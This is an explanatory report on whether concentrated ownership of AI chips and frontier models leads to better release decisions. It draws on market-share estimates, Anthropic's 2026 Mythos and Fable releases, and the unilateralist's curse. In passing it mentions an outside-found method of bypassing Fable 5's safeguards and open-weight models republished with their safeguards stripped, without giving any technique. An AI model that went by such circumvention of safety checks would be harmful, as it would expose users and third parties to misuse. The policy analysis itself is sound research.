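# Does concentrated ownership of AI compute and models lead to better deployment decisions?

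## What is owned, who decides, and what a better decision would be

A few companies own most of the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and a few developers, not always the same companies, build the most capable models. Each developer decides whether, when and to whom to release a model, and with what safeguards. Those decisions can expose people who never use the model to harm, or keep something useful from people who need it. Economists and AI policy researchers disagree about whether the decisions are better when a few developers make them or when many do. No study has directly measured how concentration affects them, so the evidence comes from economic models, other hazardous industries and what developers have done so far.

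Anthropic, an American AI company, faced a fairly clear case of this choice in April 2026, when it had to decide who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, by Anthropic's own count, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Such a model could help someone break into a hospital's network, or help the people who maintain the hospital's software protect it. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to eleven partner organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Keeping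 the model to itself would have left most of the flaws in place until somebody else found them, and selling access to everyone would have meant hoping that defenders could patch faster than attackers could attack.

Within about two months, on 9 June, Anthropic released a related model in two forms: Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, for everyone, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for trusted partners. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) contrasts the public release with the company's earlier position that no existing safeguards were sufficient. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three days after the release, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for all customers. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.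 In under three months, Anthropic had held a model back, shared it, sold a version of it, withdrawn that version because of a government order, and restored it.

### Owning chips, using chips, releasing models

*Compute* is the computing capacity (chips, data centres and the power to run them) used to train and run AI models. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the *H100-equivalent*. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI divides a chip's rated peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each rated about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for how well the chips are used.

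A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. *Developer* here means a company that trains frontier models and decides on their release, whether or not it owns the chips. A *hyperscaler* owns very large data centres and uses their capacity or rents it out. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are hyperscalers, and on some counts so is Oracle. Training produces a set of *weights*, the numbers that turn a model's inputs into outputs. The developer can keep the weights on servers it controls (a *closed* model) or publish them so that anyone can run or change the model (an *open-weight* model).

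"Owner" can mean the company that owns the chips, the one that develops the model or the one that sells access to it, and these are often different companies. Epoch AI finds that in early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the compute they used. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google splits its own chips among Google DeepMind, its other products and outside customers, some of whom compete with it. Even Meta, which owns a great deal of compute, rents some. So a hospital might use Claude through one company's cloud service after Anthropic trained the model on another company's chips, and Anthropic would still have made the decision to release it.

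A ranking of chip owners therefore doesn't show who decides on model releases. Epoch AI attributes rented compute to the chips' owner, which is sensible for its purpose, but treating its figures as shares of control over models would give Amazon a say over Claude that it may not have. The owner does have leverage, since a developer needs chips to train a model and serve it to customers. How much that leverage affects safety decisions is a separate question from who owns the hardware. Governments can also intervene without owning chips or models, as the Commerce Department did in June.

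### What a developer can take back

A *deployment decision* is a choice about whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model available, inside or outside the company, and when to withdraw it. There are five main kinds.

| Decision | What changes | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff put the model to work inside the company | Yes, unless someone has copied the weights |
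| Limited access | Chosen outsiders use it on servers the developer controls or approves | Yes for future use, but not for what they have already done with it |
| General release | Any customer can use it on the same terms | As for limited access, with far more people to disrupt |
| Publication of weights | Anyone can download, run and alter it | No |
| Withdrawal | Access ends | Yes, by restoring access, though users do not get the lost time back |

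Internal use is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places it at the closed end of the scale, as a system that a company reserves for itself. Internal use should be included on the scale. Anthropic had been running Mythos Preview on other people's software for weeks before it announced the model, and a powerful model can do damage even when only its developer uses it.

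The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the scale more finely, with separate levels for use through an application, use through code, and permission to train the model further on the customer's own data. Safeguards also vary within each level. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different filters, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later pair built the same way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the stricter filter the company added before restoring access stopped the reported method of bypassing its safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

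Unlike everything else in the table, publishing weights is irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, anyone who has kept a copy can go on using it, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends treating the choice of release channel as a safety measure. A developer can widen access gradually and watch what happens at each step before publishing the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses an intermediate option, in which part of the model runs on the user's machine and part on the developer's server, though much of the work needed to do this with frontier models remains unfinished.

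Closed models are still harder to recall than they look. A customer who has used one to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw after the developer closes the customer's account. Competitors can train a cheaper model on a closed model's answers (*distillation*), and thieves can try to steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

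### Four tests of a better decision

The definition of "better" should not assume the answer. Counting only accidents would favour whoever released least, and counting only access would have the opposite bias. Four tests cover most of what people on the various sides care about.

**Expected harm against expected benefit.** Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a compact version. He scores a release policy by its social welfare,

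W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

where b(t) is the flow of benefit at time t, H(t) the expected flow of harm, ρ the rate at which later effects count for less, and I a one-off cost for losses that nobody can reverse, such as those that persist because published weights stay published. Needless delay shows up as benefit that never arrives: the flaw in the hospital's software that nobody patched because the tool stayed in a vault.

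A private laboratory instead maximises π − χJ in Commey's notation, where π is its profit, J is the total discounted harm, and χ (chi) is the share of that harm which comes back to the laboratory through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own property. If χ is 0.1, harm worth 100 to society counts as 10 in the company's decision. The other 90 is *external harm*, which falls on other people. Bengio and colleagues judge that developers bear only part of the potential harm, but do not estimate how much. Profit also leaves out any benefit the company can't charge for, which can lead it to release too little or too late. Whether a company releases too much or too little depends on the size of the harms and benefits it leaves out, which Commey's model does not estimate. He compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted weights, and finds that each is best under some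 assumptions.

Holding a model back helps only while would-be attackers lack another route to the same capability. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, whether by theft, by building one or by waiting for a rival's release. At his baseline values, which are assumed rather than measured, sophisticated attackers wait 1.05 years on average and scattered defenders 1.43 years. After a year of restriction, a sophisticated attacker therefore has a 61% chance of holding a substitute and a scattered defender 50%. Immediate release would have given both the capability for certain, raising the attacker's chance by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50, so the restriction held back the defenders more. This alone does not justify release, because opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route, would gain nearly the full capability from it.

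Giving defenders the model early, as Anthropic did, works only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the public release comes at time τ, the probability of that is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders need six months on average and face Commey's baseline attackers, a three-month head start succeeds about 35% of the time and a one-year head start about 64%. Anthropic's partners had nine weeks before Fable 5 appeared, though its safeguards still kept the full hacking ability from the general public.

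Nobody gets every release right, so a good arrangement makes it likely that **errors are noticed and corrected**. At launch, Fable 5 gave weaker help on requests about building frontier language models, and it didn't tell the user. Anthropic had disclosed this limit in the model's technical documentation, and after an outcry it agreed within two days to make the limit visible, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Outsiders also found the bypass that led to the government's order. They were researchers at Amazon, which supplies compute to Anthropic and is a partner in Glasswing. Whether they had found a significant error is disputed, since Anthropic said that every other model it tested could produce the same attack demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the order was the mistake, and it took eighteen days to correct.

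A deployment decision can make flaws easier to notice but harder to correct. Publishing a model's weights lets many more people examine it, which makes it more likely that someone will spot a flaw, but the developer can then no longer fix it in every copy.

Another test of a deployment decision is whether the people it affects have a say. This is separate from harm and benefit, because a say is worth something even when the public chooses no more wisely than the company would have. Anthropic picked the organisations that got Mythos Preview, and its reasons were respectable. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a major attack on most of the partners it was adding could affect more than 100 million people, but those people had no part in the choice. The US government's order brought in a public authority, but one that answers to Americans, and it cut off everyone else. Some European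 lawmakers called this a "kill switch", according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, and asks for a statutory process with clear technical grounds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further and would have regulators, not developers, administer the levels of access.

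### One, few, many

The same ownership structure can pass one of these tests and fail another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work), considers merging the leading Western efforts into one. With no Western rival, the merged project would face less pressure towards *racing*, which means developing or releasing faster than the firms together would choose because each fears losing to another. That should help with timing. But fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose malpractice, and the rest of the world would have less access and influence. Forethought calls the overall effect very unclear and guesses, with little confidence, that merging would do more harm than good.

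The comparison covers four structures: a single project, a few firms, many firms, and many holders of open weights. *Concentration* is the degree to which a few owners hold most of a supply. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. A market with one firm scores 10,000, one with four equal firms scores 2,500, and one with forty equal firms scores 250. The index works for chips or model sales but poorly for open weights, because even in a very concentrated market, a single developer can give a million people control of its model within hours by releasing the weights.

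Whether a few developers decide better than many is a different question from whether one decides better than a few, and people often conflate the two when arguing about AI. If forty developers shrink to four, each still fears its rivals, perhaps more than before because fewer firms share the market. If the four become one, the domestic race ends, and so does the scrutiny that competitors give each other. Foreign rivals remain in either case. Forethought's note compares one Western project with several, so the doubts it raises about a merger are not evidence that forty developers would decide better than four.

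## How concentrated AI compute and frontier models are

How concentrated AI is depends on what one counts. Nvidia designed most of the world's AI chips, five companies own most of them, and three developers have built every model that set a capability record since March 2023. Yet the biggest developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and several other companies have models that are only months behind the best.

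The HHI measures concentration in most of these layers on one scale. Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a market with more than 1,800 points is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves a market above that threshold and adds more than 100 points. They set the threshold to protect customers from high prices and poor products, so it is a useful reference point for concentration but has no particular bearing on safety. The shares in the table come from Epoch AI's estimates, except those in the last row, which come from an investment firm's survey. The index values are calculated from those shares.

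| Layer | Date | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design, by computing power sold | End of 2025 | Nvidia about 65%, Google almost 20% | About 4,600 or more |
| Chip ownership | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Google about 25%, four other hyperscalers 46% | About 1,150 to 1,550 |
| Chip use, as a share of all AI compute | December 2025 | OpenAI about 11%, Google DeepMind about 10% | About 325 from five developers, plus an unknown remainder |
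| Chip use, among those five developers only | December 2025 | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26% | About 2,220 |
| Business spending on language models | 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | About 2,770 to 2,910 |

### Who designs the chips and who owns them

Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world total at roughly 20 million. Google's TPUs made up almost 4 million of that. Nvidia and Google alone therefore contribute about 4,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of squared percentage market shares. Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed most of the remaining chips.

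Manufacturing is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the leading chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so all four compete for capacity at the same factories. Nvidia's lead among chip designers is under some pressure. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is half of what Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

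Ownership of AI chips is less concentrated than chip design. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google held about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

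To turn these shares into an index, square Google's 25 to get 625. The other four companies share 46%, and the sum of their squares is smallest if they are equal, at 11.5% each:

625 + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154

The five owners contribute at least about 1,150 points, and more if the other four are unequal in size. Epoch puts Meta at about 10%. If none of the five is larger than Google or smaller than China's 5%, the most unequal split is roughly 25, 25, 10, 6 and 5, which comes to 1,411. The remaining 29% of the world's compute adds at most about 140 if no other owner has more than 5%. The total therefore stays below 1,800 even with the most unequal split.

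Developers who rent compute face a tighter market. They can't rent Meta's chips, because Meta has no cloud business, and Google says only about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division. Some of that half runs Google's own models for business customers.

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates chip sales from vendors' revenue and typical prices, then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia discloses that its four or five biggest customers account for around half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each of them buys. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch takes the split from market analysts and checks it against the companies' reported capital spending. For example, analysts attributed about 11% of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Meta. Keeping that figure for 2025 would have implied that Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending fell in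 a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch raised it to about 13%. Epoch then runs its model many times with different plausible values and reports the median.

The evidence is thinnest for Oracle, which few analysts cover, and for AMD's chips, where Epoch extends estimates from 2024 through 2025. Epoch also counts most chips when the vendor books the sale, which can be months before they are switched on. In April 2026 Epoch found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The error had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). An early version of the estimate gave the five hyperscalers about two-thirds of the world's compute. If the total is 5% smaller, their share rises to about 70%.

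A difference of two or three percentage points therefore means little. The larger rise from 63% to 71% is probably real, but it may not continue. Nvidia said customers outside its top five led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. Developers may also start to own more of the compute they use, since Broadcom plans to sell TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic.

### Who uses them

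OpenAI probably used more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts its compute in December 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Google DeepMind follows at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory at 1.00 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), at 0.62 million.

The five developers' share of the world's AI compute depends on how quickly buyers get their chips running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, the total drops to about 12 million and their share rises to 51%. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged from rougher figures that the five together probably used less than half, with OpenAI at 10% to 15%.

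On the three-month assumption, the five developers' shares contribute only about 325 points to the index. Epoch has no full breakdown of the rest, but it thinks smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on Instagram, account for much of it. If the market is defined as just the five developers, the same data give about 2,220 points, slightly more than the 2,000 for five equal firms.

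The same chips can look like a dispersed market or a highly concentrated one, depending on how widely one counts. Thousands of organisations have enough compute to run or adapt a useful model, so the wider count is right for decisions about ordinary models. The narrower count is more accurate for decisions about a model more capable than any before it, because every recent record has come from one of the five.

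The figures for use are less certain than those for ownership. Only OpenAI, of the five, has disclosed its total capacity over time, and it gave that capacity as electrical power, reaching 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch converts this into chips by assuming that the mix of chips OpenAI bought resembled the mix Nvidia sold. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of spending on cloud compute in 2025, is nearly the same.

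Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, an awkward source for a competitor's size. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, while reported compute spending implies 42%. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons for the gap, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, but can't resolve it. The plausible range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides up its chips. Epoch says its models involve some guesswork. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind could easily be an error.

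OpenAI's share of the world's compute grew in 2025, as its compute roughly quadrupled while the world's tripled. Anthropic was probably growing faster than OpenAI. In a simple illustration by Epoch, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and keep quadrupling theirs each year while the total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. This is not a forecast, since the companies would need a great deal of money and their suppliers would have to deliver. But Anthropic's spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch's latest figures have it growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

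To add capacity, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 from a competitor, Musk's company, which had built the Memphis data centre for its own models. The site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A deal like this doesn't change who owns the chips, but it reduces the number of developers with enough compute to compete at the frontier.

### Who has the best model

Epoch tracks which frontier model is best by combining many benchmark results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Market shares don't work for frontier models, because a developer either has the best model or doesn't. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder reports from Epoch's analysis that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and that by June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven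 weeks.

In eight of the 17 changes of top model in Epoch AI's table of scores, one OpenAI model replaced another, as when GPT-5.4 Pro replaced GPT-5.3 Codex in March 2026, so the turnover only partly reflects competition between companies. In the other nine, the lead passed between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the only companies to have held it. By the release dates in the table, OpenAI had the top model for about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026. Google held the lead twice, for a total of about six weeks.

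Many of these leads were also too small to mean much. Anthropic's Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with a score of 162.5, compared with 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, but each score had a margin of error of about three points either way. The table covers only models that Epoch could test. It omits Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April 2026, so a developer's actual lead can be longer than the table shows.

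More companies are close behind the leaders, and their scores don't follow the ranking of chip owners. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4 in August. Both scored higher than any model Google had released by then, although the margins of error overlap. Google owns about five times as much compute as all Chinese companies together, although those companies can also rent chips abroad. Meta, with about 10% of the world's compute, had reached 154.3. A company evidently needs a lot of chips to get near the frontier, but beyond that point more chips don't guarantee a better model.

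Open-weight models are also among those trailing the leaders. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Epoch AI, 2026), Edwards and Emberson estimate that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at three months. The gap in scores averages 8 points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

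A four-month lag between frontier and open-weight models gives a few companies only a short time to have a capability to themselves. In Commey's model of withheld releases, sophisticated attackers need about a year on average to find a substitute for a restricted model. If the four-month lag also applied to dangerous skills, they could wait for the next good open-weight release instead. The lag may be longer on particular tasks such as hacking, because four months is an average over many benchmarks. Still, concentration at the frontier currently means, roughly, that two or three companies decide first what to do with a new capability, and a larger and less predictable group can decide again within months.

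### Who buys

Large companies buy AI models from several suppliers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) cites a January 2026 survey of 100 executives at very large companies, in which 81% said their company was using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68% in mid-2025. Some companies use several suppliers because different models are better at different jobs. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, began with only OpenAI's models and added Anthropic's and Google's after its own tests showed that Google's were strongest at drafting and OpenAI's at pre-trial analysis. JPMorgan built its internal system so that it could switch between suppliers.

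Business spending on language models is less spread out. In 2025 Anthropic took 40% of it, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares contribute 2,770 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the remaining 12% can add at most 144. In 2023 OpenAI had 50%, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, which together contributed about 2,690 points. The market was highly concentrated in both years.

These figures come from interested parties. Menlo Ventures, which publishes the spending shares, has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz, which surveyed the 100 executives, has invested in OpenAI. Costa compares the figures with payment records and other data and finds that the disagreements tend to favor the company each publisher has invested in. The sources agree more closely that there are a few large suppliers and that customers use several of them.

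A company that uses several suppliers may still find it hard to switch between them. Only 11% of business teams changed their model provider in the year before the 2025 survey, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already had. But a company with three suppliers can move some of its work without negotiating a new contract, which probably helped many of Anthropic's customers when Fable 5 became unavailable in June. Customers' ability to move work this way also makes it more costly for a developer to hold a model back.

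### Why there are so few, and whether there will be one

Some economists and lawyers expect the number to fall further. A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. In symbols, if C is the cost of producing a given quantity,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Railways are the standard example of a natural monopoly, because a second track is expensive to build and carries few extra passengers. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the same features. Training a model costs the same whether ten people use it or a billion, so the developer with the most customers can have the lowest cost per answer. Those customers also supply data that helps improve the model, which attracts more customers. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject both parts of this argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*.

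On costs, Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that frontier models are cheap to imitate. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics reply that this figure leaves out the research behind the training run. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but point out that OpenAI's figure leaves out its research too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did for about the same price. They cite an estimate that better methods halve the cost of training a model to a given standard every eight months. They argue that if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast, a second railway would have followed the first within a few years.

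Followers also stay close because performance rises with training compute according to a power law, so each further improvement takes a much larger increase in compute than the last. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute ends up somewhat behind, not ten times worse. The four-month lag of open-weight models fits this account well. Goldstein and Salib put the lag at about six months.

Goldstein and Salib's argument that fixed costs are too small to keep competitors out is much more convincing for models that are nearly as good as the best than for the best. They compare the cost of training GPT-5, perhaps $1 billion, with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. But one training run is a small part of what it costs to stay at the frontier. According to Epoch, OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development, which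 includes the experiments and failed attempts before a final run. Half of its $16.3 billion compute bill is about $8 billion, or more than half of its revenue, and the cost recurs every year. A market with costs like that probably has room for several frontier developers, but not for dozens.

They have the better case on user data. Since late 2024 developers have relied more on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems in a simulated environment and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This takes skilled engineers and good environments more than a large stock of users' conversations. The spending figures also support their case. OpenAI had by far the best-known chatbot and half of business spending in 2023, but it lost nearly half of that share in two years. If user data had been decisive, Anthropic should have found it much harder to catch up.

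The shortage of chips favours companies that can pay in advance, though neither side's argument depends on it. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, and thinks the most likely cause is demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. In April alone, Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of further capacity. A new developer has to bid against contracts of that size. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) that concentration may also increase through companies that operate at several layers at once, as Google does with chips, data centres and models, and through circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products.

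The use of AI to do AI research could matter more than any of these. A developer with the best model can use it to build the next one before anyone else has access. It can also withhold that help from others, as Anthropic did when it made Fable 5 weaker at building frontier language models. If research done this way speeds up progress enough, competitors will no longer be able to catch up by cheaply imitating the leader. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That measures usage, not how much faster the researchers work as a result. A compounding advantage should eventually lengthen everyone else's lag. The open-weight lag grew from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, but a one-month change is too small to show whether this is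 happening.

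## The case for few owners

One argument for having only a few companies develop frontier models is that each additional owner is another chance for somebody to release something dangerous. Others are that a developer without close rivals has time to test, that thieves have fewer places to steal from, and that three companies can reach an agreement that thirty can't. None of these arguments depends on big companies being wiser than small ones. Nobody has tested the claims directly on AI releases. The support for them comes from a simple probability model, a few historical cases and reasoning about incentives.

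### The most optimistic owner decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin introduced a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody, the person with the highest opinion of the action decides for all of them. This happens in the paper's model even though everyone wants what is best for all and is as likely to underestimate the action's value as to overestimate it.

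Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each owner estimates that value with a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An owner releases the model if its estimate comes out above zero. For that to happen the error must be greater than +1, which has a probability p of 0.1587, or about 16%. If N owners judge independently and any of them can release, the probability that at least one does is

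P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This comes to 16% for one owner, 40% for three and 58% for five. With forty owners the harmful release is almost certain.

The same arithmetic makes a good release more likely when there are more owners. If the true value is +1, a single owner wrongly holds the model back 16% of the time, but three owners all hold it back only 0.4% of the time. Whether extra owners cause more mistakes overall depends on how many of the proposed releases are good. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, three owners do better than one when more than about 61% of proposed releases are good, and five do better than one above about 73%. For most software, the share of good releases is well above these thresholds. The curse is a reason for few owners only when a large share of releases would be harmful, or when the harmful ones would do far more damage than the good ones do good.

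This argument also depends on any owner being able to release a model alone. If a majority of the owners must agree first, adding owners makes a harmful release less likely.

| Owners and their errors | Harmful release happens if any owner can act | Harmful release happens if a majority must agree | Every owner withholds a good release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Three, independent | 40% | 7% | 0.4% |
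| Five, independent | 58% | 3% | 0.01% |
| Three, correlation of 0.5 | 32% | 12% | 3% |
| Five, correlation of 0.5 | 41% | 11% | 1.5% |
| Any number, identical errors | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Five independent owners do much worse than one if each can act alone, but much better than one if they vote. Bostrom and colleagues find that a majority vote among five does nearly as well as an all-knowing judge would. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also recommends building institutions that make situations in which each party can act alone rarer. Merging the owners would do that, but so would any rule that stops one owner from overriding the rest, and the curse is a better argument for such a rule than for a merger.

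The vote helps only if the outvoted owners obey it. If one of the five owners ignores the result and follows its own judgment, the chance of a harmful release rises from 3% to 17%, slightly higher than with a single owner.

The bottom half of the table probably describes AI developers better. They hire from the same universities, read the same research and run many of the same tests, so when one overlooks a danger, the others may well overlook it too. Shared errors weaken the curse, because the most optimistic of five similar judges isn't much more optimistic than the average, but they weaken the remedy more. With a correlation of 0.5, going from three voters to five hardly helps, and if everyone makes exactly the same mistake, forty owners are no better or worse than one.

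Voting also can't remove a bias that all the voters share. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who can act leaves them out. Nearly by definition, the developers of frontier models decided that building them was worth the risk. A vote among these developers on whether to release a model would leave out the most worried experts and everyone else the release affects.

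Owners who know about the curse can also allow for it without talking to each other. An experienced bidder at an auction bids less than an item seems to be worth, because winning suggests that everyone else saw less value in it. In the same way, an owner can ask why nobody else has released a similar model. When Bostrom and colleagues assume that good and bad projects are equally common, the best policy is to act only if a project's estimated value is above 0.54 when there are two owners, or above 1 when there are four. They doubt that real people can follow such a policy.

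*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* is more hopeful. It considers scientists deciding whether to publish a risky paper. If fifteen scientists each act on a private judgment that is right 75% of the time, a harmful paper has a 99% chance of being published. If they all reason strategically, a scientist who favours publishing does so only about 15% of the time, and the chance of harmful publication drops to about 43%. A majority vote would reduce it much further, to below 2%. The post also cites research showing that companies bid quite rationally in US federal auctions. But AI developers have less incentive to be careful, because others bear part of the damage from a premature release, whereas a company that overpays at auction loses its own money.

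The curse's critics draw their best evidence from history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who were right to act against the prevailing view, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that most fields need more of them. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't, and they accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall. They explain this by arguing that churches, employers and custom used to hold people back too much, so the curse partly corrected an opposite bias. That offers little reassurance about AI, because a company with investors to satisfy and competitors a few months behind is already under pressure to release, and the curse makes release even more likely.

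Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions usually limit the curse's effects. For example, he thinks a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later testing is meant to catch them. He expects the curse to matter most for new technologies with little regulation and a small chance of disaster, such as future AI. He also thinks large technology companies should worry about it more than small ones, since they can release a harmful product to many people before any regulator reacts. On that view, concentrating the industry reduces the number of people who can make the mistake but increases the harm each of them can cause.

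The model fits open-weight releases best. It assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. That is wrong for an AI model on the developer's own servers, where one company may use strict filters and another hardly any. Once the weights are public, the original developer's filters matter much less. The European think tank CFG reports in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed. It adds that the decision to publish rests solely on each developer's judgment, without shared standards.

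### Time to test

A developer whose nearest rival is a year behind can spend six months testing a model and still release first, but a developer with a one-month lead would lose it by testing that long. Recent leads have lasted only weeks, so a developer that wants a long test risks being overtaken.

In Forethought's note on merging the Western projects, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson apply the same reasoning to countries. The further the United States is ahead of China, the less it needs to hurry, so speeding up now could let it go more slowly later. They think a pause would be most valuable between the arrival of human-level AI and that of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), when AI might first threaten humanity's survival. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill gives another reason for waiting until then to slow down.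 Once AI systems can do research themselves, a developer can put far more work into safety each month than it can with human researchers alone. He thinks even a few months at that point could be hugely valuable.

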